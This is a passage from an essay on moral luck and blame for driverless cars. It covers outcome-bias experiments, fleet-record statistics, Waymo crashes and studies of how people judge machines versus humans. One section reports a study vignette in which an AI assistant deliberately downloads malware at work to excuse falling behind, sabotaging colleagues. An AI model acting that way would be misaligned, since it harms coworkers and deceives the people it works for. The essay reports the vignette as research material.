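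To find out why the outcome matters to people who see only one version, Kneer and Machery asked another 566 participants what the mother had known and how likely an accident had been. Those who read that the boy drowned put the probability at 59% on average, and those who read that he was fine put it at 47%. Participants who read about the drowning did not think the mother knew or believed any more about the danger, but they agreed more strongly that she should have. The death made the accident look more likely in advance, which made the mother look more negligent and her conduct more wrong. In the toymaker story, allowing for these two judgements removed the outcome's effect on blame, but a direct effect on punishment remained.

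This could be hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was always likely. It could also be a reasonable inference of the kind Richards describes, since accidents do happen more often when people take bigger risks. Kneer and Skoczeń (2022), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten further experiments with 2,043 participants and concluded that the effect was mostly bias, except in judgements about punishment. They found that asking people to estimate the risk before learning the outcome, or to imagine a different outcome, reduced the bias somewhat. An expert's statement of how likely the harm had been beforehand worked best.

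Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, also trace most of the effect of outcomes on blame to judged negligence, but leave open whether inferring negligence from outcomes is biased. Participants read about a man who kills a suspected intruder, who turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. In a second experiment, which also included versions where nobody was hurt, participants usually gave heavy punishments only if the outcome was bad and they thought the man was negligent. This is close to Otsuka's compromise, but applies to punishment rather than blame.

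Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle hardly arises for blame, because so few people have the intuition that creates it. That may go too far. Participants who read both versions always read the tragic one first, and seeing the two together may have pushed them to be consistent. The participants were also recruited online in the United States. And a majority can be wrong about blame, so a survey can't refute Hartman's argument. But Moore relies on people's reactions as his evidence, and his case is weaker if most of those reactions disappear once people see both outcomes. Outside experiments, people rarely see both. A news report about a robotaxi crash describes one outcome, and its readers never hear about the many trips on which the same software took the same risk and nobody was hurt. (Whether people blame machines and humans differently for the same harm is a separate question, with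 its own experiments.)

### From one driver to a fleet

Even a fatal crash is weak evidence that a driver was careless. Suppose half of all drivers are careful and half are careless, and that over a lifetime of driving the careful ones have a 0.5% chance of a fatal crash and the careless ones a 1% chance. Learning only that a driver had a fatal crash raises the odds that they were careless from even to 2 to 1, so a third of the drivers who have such crashes are careful. A clean record is almost no evidence of care, because 99% of careless drivers have one too.

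A fleet can cover thousands of driving lifetimes with the same software. Suppose its software is either as good as a careful driver or as bad as a careless one, and the odds are even to begin with. After n lifetimes of driving and k fatal crashes, the odds that it is careless are:

odds = 2ᵏ × e^(−0.005n)

Each fatal crash doubles the odds that the software is careless, and each lifetime of driving lowers them by about half a per cent. Over 10,000 lifetimes, careful software would have about 50 fatal crashes, and rarely fewer than 36 or more than 64. Careless software would have about 100, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. If the fleet had 100 fatal crashes, the odds that the software was careless would be more than 200 million to 1. Resultant luck largely averages out over a record this long, so the record measures how safely the software drives.

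How well results distinguish careful software from careless software depends on which crashes one counts. If a driving lifetime is 700,000 miles (fifty years at 14,000 miles a year), Waymo's 271 million miles are only about 390 lifetimes. Over that distance, we would expect careful software to have about two fatal crashes and careless software about four. Waymo's cars have been in three, which leaves the odds between the two at 1.15 to 1, almost where they started. Injury crashes are more informative, because chance could plausibly move Waymo's count by about 27 either way, far too little to explain its lead over average drivers.

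The philosophers' disagreement makes little difference to how one should judge a fleet with a large enough record. Zimmerman and Enoch would judge a company by the risk it chose to impose, and the record measures that risk. Richards treats results as evidence, and a record this large is strong evidence. Moore and Hartman also count the harm done, but over 10,000 lifetimes that harm is close to the expected harm. A company also has a good deal of control over its crash rate, through how it designs and tests the cars and where it sends them, even though it does not control whether a child runs out on a particular street. Judging it by that rate is therefore compatible with the control principle.

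A company whose software will cover 10,000 lifetimes of driving can predict fairly well, before the first trip, how many deaths it will cause. The company therefore cannot claim, as a careless driver truthfully can, that it never expected to kill anyone. The same is true of a government that licenses human drivers.

### The luck that remains

Luck affects which flaws a developer's tests reveal, and more driving does not remove its effect. Suppose two equally diligent companies have software with the same hidden flaw, which causes a fatal error about once every 10 million miles. Each company tests its cars for 10 million miles with a human ready to take over. The chance that the flaw shows up at least once is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. Suppose one company sees the flaw and fixes it, but the other does not see it during testing. Over the next 100 million miles, the second company's cars will kill about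 ten people unless someone finds the flaw first. Further driving only makes the difference between the companies' records clearer, because every car in the second fleet carries the flaw. The records are therefore a good guide to which fleet is safer, but a poor guide to which company was more careful.

A company can also be lucky in who happens to be on the road when a known flaw appears. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had repeatedly driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Claims Journal's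 *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles.

A car that passes a stopped school bus may kill a child or hit nobody, and the software is the same in both cases. Otsuka thinks blame depends on whether the company could have avoided taking the risk, so Waymo would not have been to blame for a death that happened before anyone knew about the flaw, if reasonable testing would have missed it. Once Waymo knew that its cars were passing stopped school buses, it chose to keep them driving near schools. If a child had died after that, Otsuka would blame Waymo more than if none had. Zimmerman would blame it equally either way, so he would not accept the absence of a collision as a defence.

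Averaging doesn't help the victim either. In the invented city from the first section, the fleet's deaths would average about 20 a year and usually fall between 12 and 29. The operator can plan for a total in that range, but residents can't plan for their own outcomes that way, because each of them either lives or dies.

### A death in Dallas

Just after 11:30 p.m. on 7 August 2026, an SUV hit a man who was crossing Maple Avenue in Dallas outside a crosswalk and knocked him into a Waymo coming the other way. He died in hospital. Fox 4's *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (2026) attributes this account to the police, who added that both vehicles stopped. Templeton (2026), in *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault*, reports that the SUV was doing 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and threw the man about 30 feet. The empty Waymo had detected him from about 150 feet away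 and slowed from 24 mph to 5 mph in case he walked into its lane. He hit its left rear side. The police said that nobody was at fault.

The SUV's driver is more like the driver with the neglected brakes than Williams's lorry driver. Templeton notes that driving 5 mph over the limit is common in Texas, and other drivers who did it that night presumably got home without hitting anyone. By Zimmerman's reasoning, the SUV's driver is no more to blame than they are.

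The Waymo's part in the crash is a clear case of resultant luck. Templeton points out that if the car had not braked, it might have been well past the spot before the man reached it. Slowing down for a pedestrian is nearly always right, but here it may have put the car in his way. Enoch would judge the braking as he judges the coach, by what was likely at the time, and by that standard it was a good decision. Templeton also thinks the 5 mph contact was probably not the main cause of death, but the crash raised Waymo's count of fatal crashes from two to three. Human drivers have crashes like this too, and over enough miles such crashes would make up a similar share of both records. But one makes a large difference when Waymo's total is only three.

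Luck also explains part of the difference between this crash and Cruise's in 2023, when another driver likewise threw a pedestrian into a driverless car's path. Templeton thinks the Cruise car's design was partly responsible for what followed, because the car could have noticed her in the crosswalk and held back when the light turned green. But the man in Dallas hit the side of the Waymo and fell onto the road, so the Waymo never had to detect a person underneath it, which the Cruise car failed to do. In Nagel's terms, Waymo had good circumstantial luck.

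How much a driver controls also depends on the driver's abilities. In an earlier fatal crash, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a driveway, and a hit-and-run driver then killed him. A human driver watching the driveway could hardly have prevented that. A Waymo constantly watches the road behind it, and Templeton suggests that it could have abandoned the turn and accelerated away. He thinks it would be foolish to hold early robotaxis to that standard, but reasonable to expect more of them as they improve. This is consistent with the control principle, because a machine that sees more and reacts faster has more within its control, which leaves its makers with fewer excuses.

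The SUV's driver may well feel agent-regret, but nobody was in the Waymo to feel it. A spokesperson said the company was "deeply saddened", Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports, which is something a bystander could also say. (What a company owes the family beyond sympathy is a question about answerability.)

### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), relies on video from the car and the school. According to that account, the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was driving away at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. The girl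 got out of the last of five cars queuing on the other side of the street and ran between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. This was the second time that one of the company's cars had made contact with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo defended the car by comparing it with a human driver. It said that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that its model estimated a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the human driver's impact would have carried more than five times as much energy. The comparison has the merit of judging the car by what it did, without giving it credit for the girl's luck in escaping serious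 injury.

But the comparison takes the car's speed as given. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects to companies calling crashes unavoidable without asking how a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risks. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver would have slowed down amid the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious so near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles around.

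A rough calculation suggests how much the speed mattered. When a car brakes at a steady rate, the drop in the square of its speed depends only on how hard it brakes and for how far. For the Waymo, and for the attentive human in its model, that drop was:

Waymo: 17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9

Modelled human: 17² − 14² = 93, and √93 ≈ 9.6

The square roots are the highest speeds from which each could have stopped before reaching the girl, with the same braking over the same distance. If the Waymo had still been driving at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, it would probably have stopped in time. A human driving past the queue at 9 mph would probably have stopped in time too, even with ordinary reactions, which in Waymo's model were much worse than the car's. The calculation assumes that the girl would have run into the road at the same point ahead of the car.

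Waymo and Koopman therefore disagree about where luck begins. Waymo treats the car's arrival beside the queue at 17 mph as luck and judges only what the car did next. Koopman also judges the speed. He has the stronger case, because the software controlled the speed, the car had just dropped someone off at the school, and children get out of cars in a drop-off queue.

Hindsight could still make Koopman's criticism look stronger than it is. Now that a child has run out, it seems obvious that one would, just as the drowning made the accident in the bathroom look more likely. The criticism's strength depends on how likely this was beforehand and how much the danger would fall if the cars drove more slowly near schools. Waymo is better placed than anyone to estimate both, because its cars record what they pass. The estimates would apply well beyond this crash, since NHTSA put the number of cars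 running that version of the software at about 3,067.

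## How people judge humans and machines for the same harm

The experiments on the mother and the toymaker compared one person with another. Psychologists have also compared people with machines, usually by telling different groups the same story and changing only who or what caused the harm. If people judge machines more harshly, they may reject a system that would save lives, so it matters whether they are prejudiced or responding to a real difference. Most of these experiments date from before 2025, when few participants would have ridden in a driverless car. Nearly all use invented stories, so they are a better guide to how people reason than to how strongly the public feels now.

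### Intentions and outcomes

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian et al., 2021) reports more than 80 experiments with 5,904 people in the United States. Each participant read either about actions by humans or about the same actions by machines, such as accidentally excavating a grave. People were less forgiving of machines in accidents, especially if somebody was physically hurt. A general dislike of machines would not explain the results, because people were harder on humans when the action was unfair, and they minded losing jobs to technology less than to offshoring or temporary foreign workers.

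Hidalgo's explanation is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. He bases it on a statistical model, described in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, that predicts how wrong people think an action is from how harmful and how intentional they think it is:

wrongness = a + b₁ × harm + b₂ × intention + b₃ × (harm × intention)

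The last term allows harm to count for more when it looks deliberate. Hidalgo fitted the model separately for humans and machines and called the results "moral functions". Judged wrongness rose almost entirely with harm for machines, but with harm and intention together for humans. If people had just preferred humans, the two functions would have differed by a constant amount.

Hidalgo and colleagues also found that people tend to see a human's action as either fully intended or hardly intended, but give machines middling scores for intention. People therefore excuse a human who causes an accident more fully than they excuse a machine, because they see the human's action as less intended.

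*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) tested whether the difference in judgment depends on how much of a mind people think the machine has. In the study, 625 people in Britain read about an agent called Alice. About 118 read that Alice was human. The rest read about one of four machines, described as having or lacking agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel). Everyone then rated Alice's conduct in nine scenarios. In one, Alice is delivering groceries, swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian.

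Most of the differences between humans and machines in the book appeared again, but they were smaller. The fitted functions give the following wrongness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for actions at the extremes of harm and intention:

| Action | Human | All machines | Low-agency machines | High-agency machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very harmful, not intended | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Very harmful, fully intended | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
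| Harmless, fully intended | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

People judged a severe accident much more harshly if a machine caused it. Describing the machine as able to plan and act removed most of that difference, while describing it as able to feel had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agency makes people give less weight to harm and more to intention. The finding about harm is solid because it holds in both versions of their regression. The finding about intention is weaker because they left out a term that was significant in only one version. When that version includes the term, intention matters less for high-agency machines at the typical level of harm. Harm and intention also account for only 27% of the variation in how wrong people thought the machines' actions were, compared with 51% for the human's.

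Giving intention less weight when judging a machine is partly reasonable. Learning that a driver did not mean to hit someone rules out the worst kind of driver, but learning the same about software rules out very little, because crashes are unintended with both good and bad software. Judging software by its results also makes sense over a long record, but participants in these experiments read about only one accident at a time.

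This reasoning also does not explain why an accident should seem worse when a machine causes it. Perhaps people assume that a machine's accident comes from a flaw someone could have fixed, and a person's from bad luck. That may be true of some machines, but nothing in the stories indicates it. And if a few words about a machine's ability to plan can change how people judge the same accident, their judgment depends partly on how the company describes its product. Zhang and colleagues warn that a marketing team could exploit this.

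### The robot and the fertiliser

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, got a result that looks like the opposite of Hidalgo's. They told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In the dry-season versions the pollution was severe and many people fell ill, but in the rainy-season versions the fertiliser became so diluted that nobody did. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated Jarvis from 1 to 7 for wrongness and for blame.

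The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation in the ratings that one factor explains after excluding variation the others explain.

| What differed between stories | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 18.9% | 21.9% |
| Whether people fell ill | 1.8% | 0.2% (not significant) |
| Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot | 0.1% (not significant) | 3.8% |
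| Whether the effect of illness depended on the kind of agent | 2.5% | 4.0% |

In Stuart and Kneer's study, knowledge affected participants' judgments of the robot and the other agents far more than any other factor. Participants attributed about as much knowledge to the robot as to the human. When offered more cautious wording, such as that the robot merely "had information" about the pollution, they did not prefer it.

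When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the human or the company. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this an inverse outcome effect, because humans usually get more blame when the outcome is worse.

The evidence that illness made people blame the robot less is weak. The test gave p = 0.047 when the robot knew about the pollution and p = 0.078 when it did not. Neither result would be significant after a standard correction for making two comparisons. The results point the same way in separate groups of people, and combining them gives stronger evidence, with p of about 0.008. But that calculation assumes that Stuart and Kneer set out to test this effect. In an earlier draft, they had predicted only that people would blame humans most, companies less and robots least. With about 45 people reading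 each version of the robot story, an unexpected pattern of this size could easily be chance.

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart gave 347 people a story in which a robot knew of a 20% risk of pollution, and varied how sophisticated the robot was. Whether anyone was harmed had no significant effect on how much people blamed the robot (p = 0.418). People blamed the simplest robot, which had no concept of human health, far less than the more sophisticated ones. They also thought the company had acted more wrongly and more recklessly when it used this robot, which suggests that a more sophisticated machine can draw criticism away from its owner.

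Other experiments have also had conflicting results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans, and the answer seems to depend heavily on the story. Hong (2020) gave 248 people stories about car accidents, and they blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver. The gap was larger when the accident was worse, the reverse of the fertiliser result. In other studies that Stuart and Kneer review, people mostly found AI systems less at fault than humans for the same violation.

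The inverse outcome effect, if real, need not contradict Hidalgo's finding. His model predicts how wrong an action seems, and people can think an action very wrong without blaming the machine that did it. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), a review of research on moral judgement, likewise distinguishes wrongness, blame and punishment by how much each depends on what the wrongdoer had in mind. But the distinction between wrongness and blame cannot be the whole explanation, because in the fertiliser experiment the effect of illness on judgements of wrongness also depended slightly on the kind of agent.

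The two teams also mean different things by outcome. Hidalgo's team used each participant's own rating of harm, across scenarios that differ in many ways. Disapproving of what a machine did may lead someone to rate the harm higher, and the regression would then overstate harm's influence. Stuart and Kneer changed only the weather and its results, which isolates the effect of outcome better but covers only one story.

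The researchers suggest that when a machine hurts people, participants want to find a human who can take responsibility, and so play down the machine's part. When nobody is hurt, they have no need to find one. Shill & Co., the company in the story, is an obvious candidate. Participants in the first experiment rated only the robot, Jarvis, so we can't tell whether they shifted blame to the company. In the next experiment, they did rate the company, and harm made its decision to use the robot seem somewhat more wrong (p = 0.029) and perhaps more blameworthy (p = 0.057). These results fit the explanation, although the differences are small.

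On this account, people mainly blame someone other than the machine for what it did. It is sensible to consider whether the people who chose the machine are at fault, since on the ordinary view software cannot be. This becomes a mistake if people assume that someone must be at fault whenever the harm is bad enough.

### Sharing the controls

In many systems a person and a machine work together, and people have to divide the blame for any harm between them. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), a preprint of work published in 2020, Awad, Levine and colleagues studied blame using stories about cars with a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and in every story the car killed a pedestrian.

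In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the driver who made the mistake, with no significant difference between human and machine. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake. People then blamed the human more, by about 17 points in a study of 786 participants and 13 points in a second study of 382. In a third study, where 586 people judged cars that had to hit either one pedestrian or five, there was no such gap.

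The obvious explanation would be that people expect less of machines, but participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent. Nor was it that the machine was only assisting. The human got more blame whether he or she was the main driver or the one who should have intervened. A machine's rating also depended on its partner. As main driver it scored 57 when its partner was human and 68 when its partner was another machine, even though its own behaviour was identical. (That comparison is not entirely clean, because one manufacturer may have looked responsible for both machines' mistakes.)

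Awad and colleagues compare their results with the first fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016. Neither the system nor the driver braked for a lorry crossing the road. The press focused mostly on the driver, and a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this.

This looks like a bias in the machine's favour. The machine's score averaged the blame people gave the car and the blame they gave the company that made it. A company can be at fault for building a car that misses a pedestrian, so the bias can't be defended by saying that only the human can be at fault. The same participants also readily blamed the machine when it alone made the mistake. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers when a driver has also erred, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed.

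Two newer experiments involve more people who could be blamed. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, describes a hospital where a patient dies after an AI system wrongly gives them low priority. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, a nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it. The experiment varied the nurse's role among the 260 participants. The nurse had to approve each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no part once the system was running.

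Participants rated the nurse, the IT staff and the board much the same whether the nurse approved decisions or was able to step in, a distinction that regulators and scholars emphasize. These ratings changed sharply only when the nurse had no part. Ratings of the AI stayed the same throughout. In the other experiment, 520 people also learned whether the system followed the reasons its users would think decisive, and whether somebody understood what it could and could not do. When the system failed these conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but did not blame the nurse less.

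It makes sense to blame designers for poor design, but it is less clear that the nurse's share of the blame should stay the same if she could not have known the system was badly designed. When a hospital puts a person beside a machine, that person may take the blame without having much control. These experiments did not include a nurse making the same mistake without AI, so they are evidence about how people divide blame but do not settle whether people judge an AI's mistake more harshly than a person's.

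### Giving up on a machine after a mistake

People can reject a machine without blaming it, since blame is a judgement about something that has already happened, while acceptance is a decision about what to use next. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied this decision in *Algorithm Aversion*, using statistical models that make forecasts. They use "algorithm aversion" to mean people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm.

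In the first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used details from applications to predict how well real past students had done. Some participants first saw a model make 15 predictions and learned how accurate each one was. Others made 15 predictions themselves, others did both, and a control group did neither. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for ten more students, and they earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

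In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen a forecasting model at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat their own predictions. The model was more accurate than the participants, so they stood to earn more by choosing it. Four further studies, with between 206 and 1,036 participants each, gave similar results, including one in which the alternative was another person's forecasts. The team concludes that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who shrugs off his own bad choice of route but stops trusting a GPS that makes the same one.

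In this task, aversion to the algorithm was a bias that led to larger errors. Losing some confidence in the model after seeing it err would be rational for someone who had expected it to be nearly perfect, but people who had seen both sets of forecasts knew that the model's errors were smaller. A person might also hope to improve with practice, while a fixed formula will go on making the same mistakes. But nobody received feedback during the ten forecasts that counted, so they had no chance to learn.

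Losing confidence in a machine after seeing it make a mistake would be harder to call an error if the machine were a driverless car. The forecasting model's mistakes were ordinary misses of varying size, and 15 of them gave a fair picture of the rest. A driverless car's mistake might reveal an unknown flaw shared by every car in the fleet, in which case it can justify a larger change of opinion than the same mistake by a human driver would. How large a change depends on what the mistake reveals and how much the fleet has already driven without making it.

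A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. A slight change cannot correct a large error, so people probably gain a feeling of control more than accuracy. A robotaxi passenger has little feeling of control and little ability to improve the driving.

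### How much safer the machine has to be

People seem to want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers, not just slightly safer, before they accept them. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either self-driving or human-driven cars. They estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them, which means reducing risk by 75% to 80%. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would just meet that standard, although the survey asked about traffic risk in general, not one company's injury figures.

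*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites a RAND estimate that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. In the paper's own survey of 1,745 Americans, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average.

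Shariff and colleagues suspected that part of the reason was the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to think they are better than most others. They asked respondents what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them, and the median answer was 66%. Goodall's careful drivers had only 33% fewer crashes than average, so most respondents were claiming to be much safer than those drivers. The scale did not let anyone say they were worse than average, but a second survey of 896 people fixed this by asking what percentage of drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, although only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver.

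The people who rated themselves most highly also demanded the most safety from self-driving cars. In a third study, with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues tested whether overconfidence causes this demand by telling half of them about the better-than-average effect. Those people placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, instead of the 73rd, and asked for less safety from a human driver working for a ride-hailing company. But the safety they demanded from a self-driving car did not change significantly.

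Overconfidence is therefore a real bias, but probably not the main reason for the high demand. Some people may simply give higher answers on every slider, which would make the two answers correlate without one causing the other. The surveys also asked about rides with a company such as Uber, where the passenger would not be driving in either case. Even a driver who is better than average has no safety reason to reject a robotaxi that is safer than the available taxi driver. Comparing a self-driving car with one's own driving makes more sense for someone deciding whether to buy one, but very little sense for a regulator, who has to consider everyone on the road.

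On average, people in the third study wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. These are rankings, so 79% does not mean 79% fewer crashes. In the first two surveys, people also demanded more safety from machines, except at the lowest levels of safety, where slightly more people would accept the machine than the human driver. Shariff and colleagues suggest that a few enthusiasts would ride in a self-driving car whatever its safety record.

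They call the difference algorithm aversion, though the term describes the reaction more than it explains it. Unlike the forecasters, these participants had not just watched a machine fail. They may have doubted that a company's safety figure would hold on untested roads or in untested weather, which would be a sensible reason to want a margin. But they were asked to suppose a given level of safety. Anyone who took that literally and still demanded more safety from the machine was either objecting to something other than the risk of a crash or making a mistake. The answers were also hypothetical, and Shariff and colleagues note that passengers often go from nervous to comfortable soon after getting into such a car.

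Another possible reason is betrayal aversion, a special dislike of harm from something meant to protect. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003), who found that people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. People also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Assuming both outcomes are equally bad, they chose nearly twice the risk (2% rather than 1.01%).

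For someone who cares only about staying healthy, that choice is a mistake. Awarding damages is easier to defend, because a company that sells protection has made a promise, and customers may have taken fewer precautions because of it. A company that advertises its cars as safer than people makes a similar promise. Passengers who relied on that promise have some reason to feel betrayed if the car injures them, but a pedestrian who never chose the car has not relied on the promise in the same way.

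### From one machine to all of them

People may also hold one machine's failure against other machines. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, told participants about either a human or an AI assistant who deliberately downloads malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. Colleagues' work suffers and their managers scold them. In a neutral version, the assistant follows normal procedure. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally.

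In the first study, with 720 people, the groups were human personal assistants and chatbot assistants. One assistant's misconduct lowered opinions of both groups, and the two effects did not differ significantly. In the second study, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general.

| Group | Rating after neutral conduct | Rating after misconduct |
|---|---|---|
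| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One AI's misconduct lowered people's opinion of all AIs, but one human's misconduct did not significantly change their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see humans as varied and AIs as similar to one another. They cite 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people generalised more from an algorithm's failure in a government welfare programme than from a human official's.

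Yet the table also shows that people started with a lower opinion of humans. Even after reading about the AI that sabotaged its colleagues, they thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general. The human's misconduct confirmed a poor opinion of humans based on a lifetime of dealing with people. They were less familiar with AIs, so it was reasonable for the same misconduct to lower their opinion of AIs more. The larger change is therefore not by itself evidence of prejudice.

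Generalising from one machine's failure to another machine is more reasonable when the two have more in common. Two cars running the same software are much more alike than two human drivers, so a dangerous mistake by one is a good reason to worry about the other. Two companies' cars may share very little. Cruise's early crash rate was much worse than Waymo's, and a Cruise car dragging a pedestrian was not a good reason to give up on Waymo.

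## Whether fewer deaths can answer the people who are harmed

Someone with no bias against machines could still object to a safer machine on behalf of the people it kills. The argument for accepting the machine works only if nobody has a stronger complaint against it than against human drivers. The argument therefore depends on whether a person who is harmed can still object, for reasons other than the number of deaths, when fewer people die overall.

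### Adding up lives

The simplest way to defend the safer machine is to add up the deaths under each option and choose the smaller number. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, models how many more people would die if safer cars were delayed. In one scenario, Americans can buy cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, cover 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined, and in the near term in most of them.

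Most of the benefit comes from the cars getting better. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had driven 80% of the miles that year, they would have saved about 3,000 of them (37,000 × 0.8 × 0.1). Cars that were 90% safer would have saved about 27,000. The case for early release therefore depends heavily on the assumption that cars learn faster when more of them are on the road. Kalra thinks the best time is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than any other outcome. (RAND discloses that her spouse co-founded a company working on driverless vehicles, and says this had no influence on the research.)

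The choice has changed since 2017, because Waymo's cars are already far more than 10% safer by the injury figures. In the invented city, human drivers kill 100 people a year and the fleet would kill 20, so 80 more people die in each year without the fleet. Suppose a year's delay would let the engineers find and fix the cause of the five unexplained deaths. The fix would save five lives a year, so it would take 16 years to make up for the deaths during the delay. If the engineers could have found the cause with the fleet running, the delay would have gained nothing.

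The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, makes a similar case against delay. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's chief executive says the standard should be "progress, not perfection", as it was for seat belts and airbags. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* goes further, arguing that the main reasons for compulsory vaccination also support requiring people to use self-driving cars.

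But counting total deaths can also favour a machine that is more dangerous than people. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considers releasing cars that are not quite as safe as human drivers, because they might improve so much faster on the road that they would save more lives overall. A pedestrian who died in the first years would have faced a higher risk so that other people could be safer later. Anyone who accepts the car that is 10% safer but rejects the less safe one, even if it would eventually save as many lives, thinks that something besides the total matters.

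### Different people die

Even when the machine is safer from the first day, it does not simply rescue 80 of the 100 people whom human drivers would have killed. Suppose four of the fleet's 20 victims would have died anyway. Then the fleet spares 96 people and kills 16 who would have lived. In general, if *k* people would die either way:

people spared = 100 − *k*

people killed who would have lived = 20 − *k*

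The difference is 80 whatever *k* is, so it doesn't show how many people would die under one system but not the other. Four is probably too high. If everyone in the city faced the same risk, each of the fleet's victims would have had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among the 100. Careful drivers could not have avoided 15 of the 20 crashes either, but most of the people killed in those 15 would still have survived if humans had been driving the city's cars, because a different car would have passed at a different moment.

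The philosopher Patrick Lin raised this problem early on in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier* (2013), where he describes the reply that a net saving of lives, 16,000 a year in his example, is a good result whoever the victims are. According to a passage on the Stanford CIS site, when the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith put a similar dilemma to audiences, they were largely unconcerned as long as the number of people saved was greater than the number of different people killed.

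The audiences had a point. If the city refuses the fleet, 96 people die who would have survived if the city had accepted it, and each of them loses as much as any of the 16. The 96 are easy to overlook because nobody can name them.

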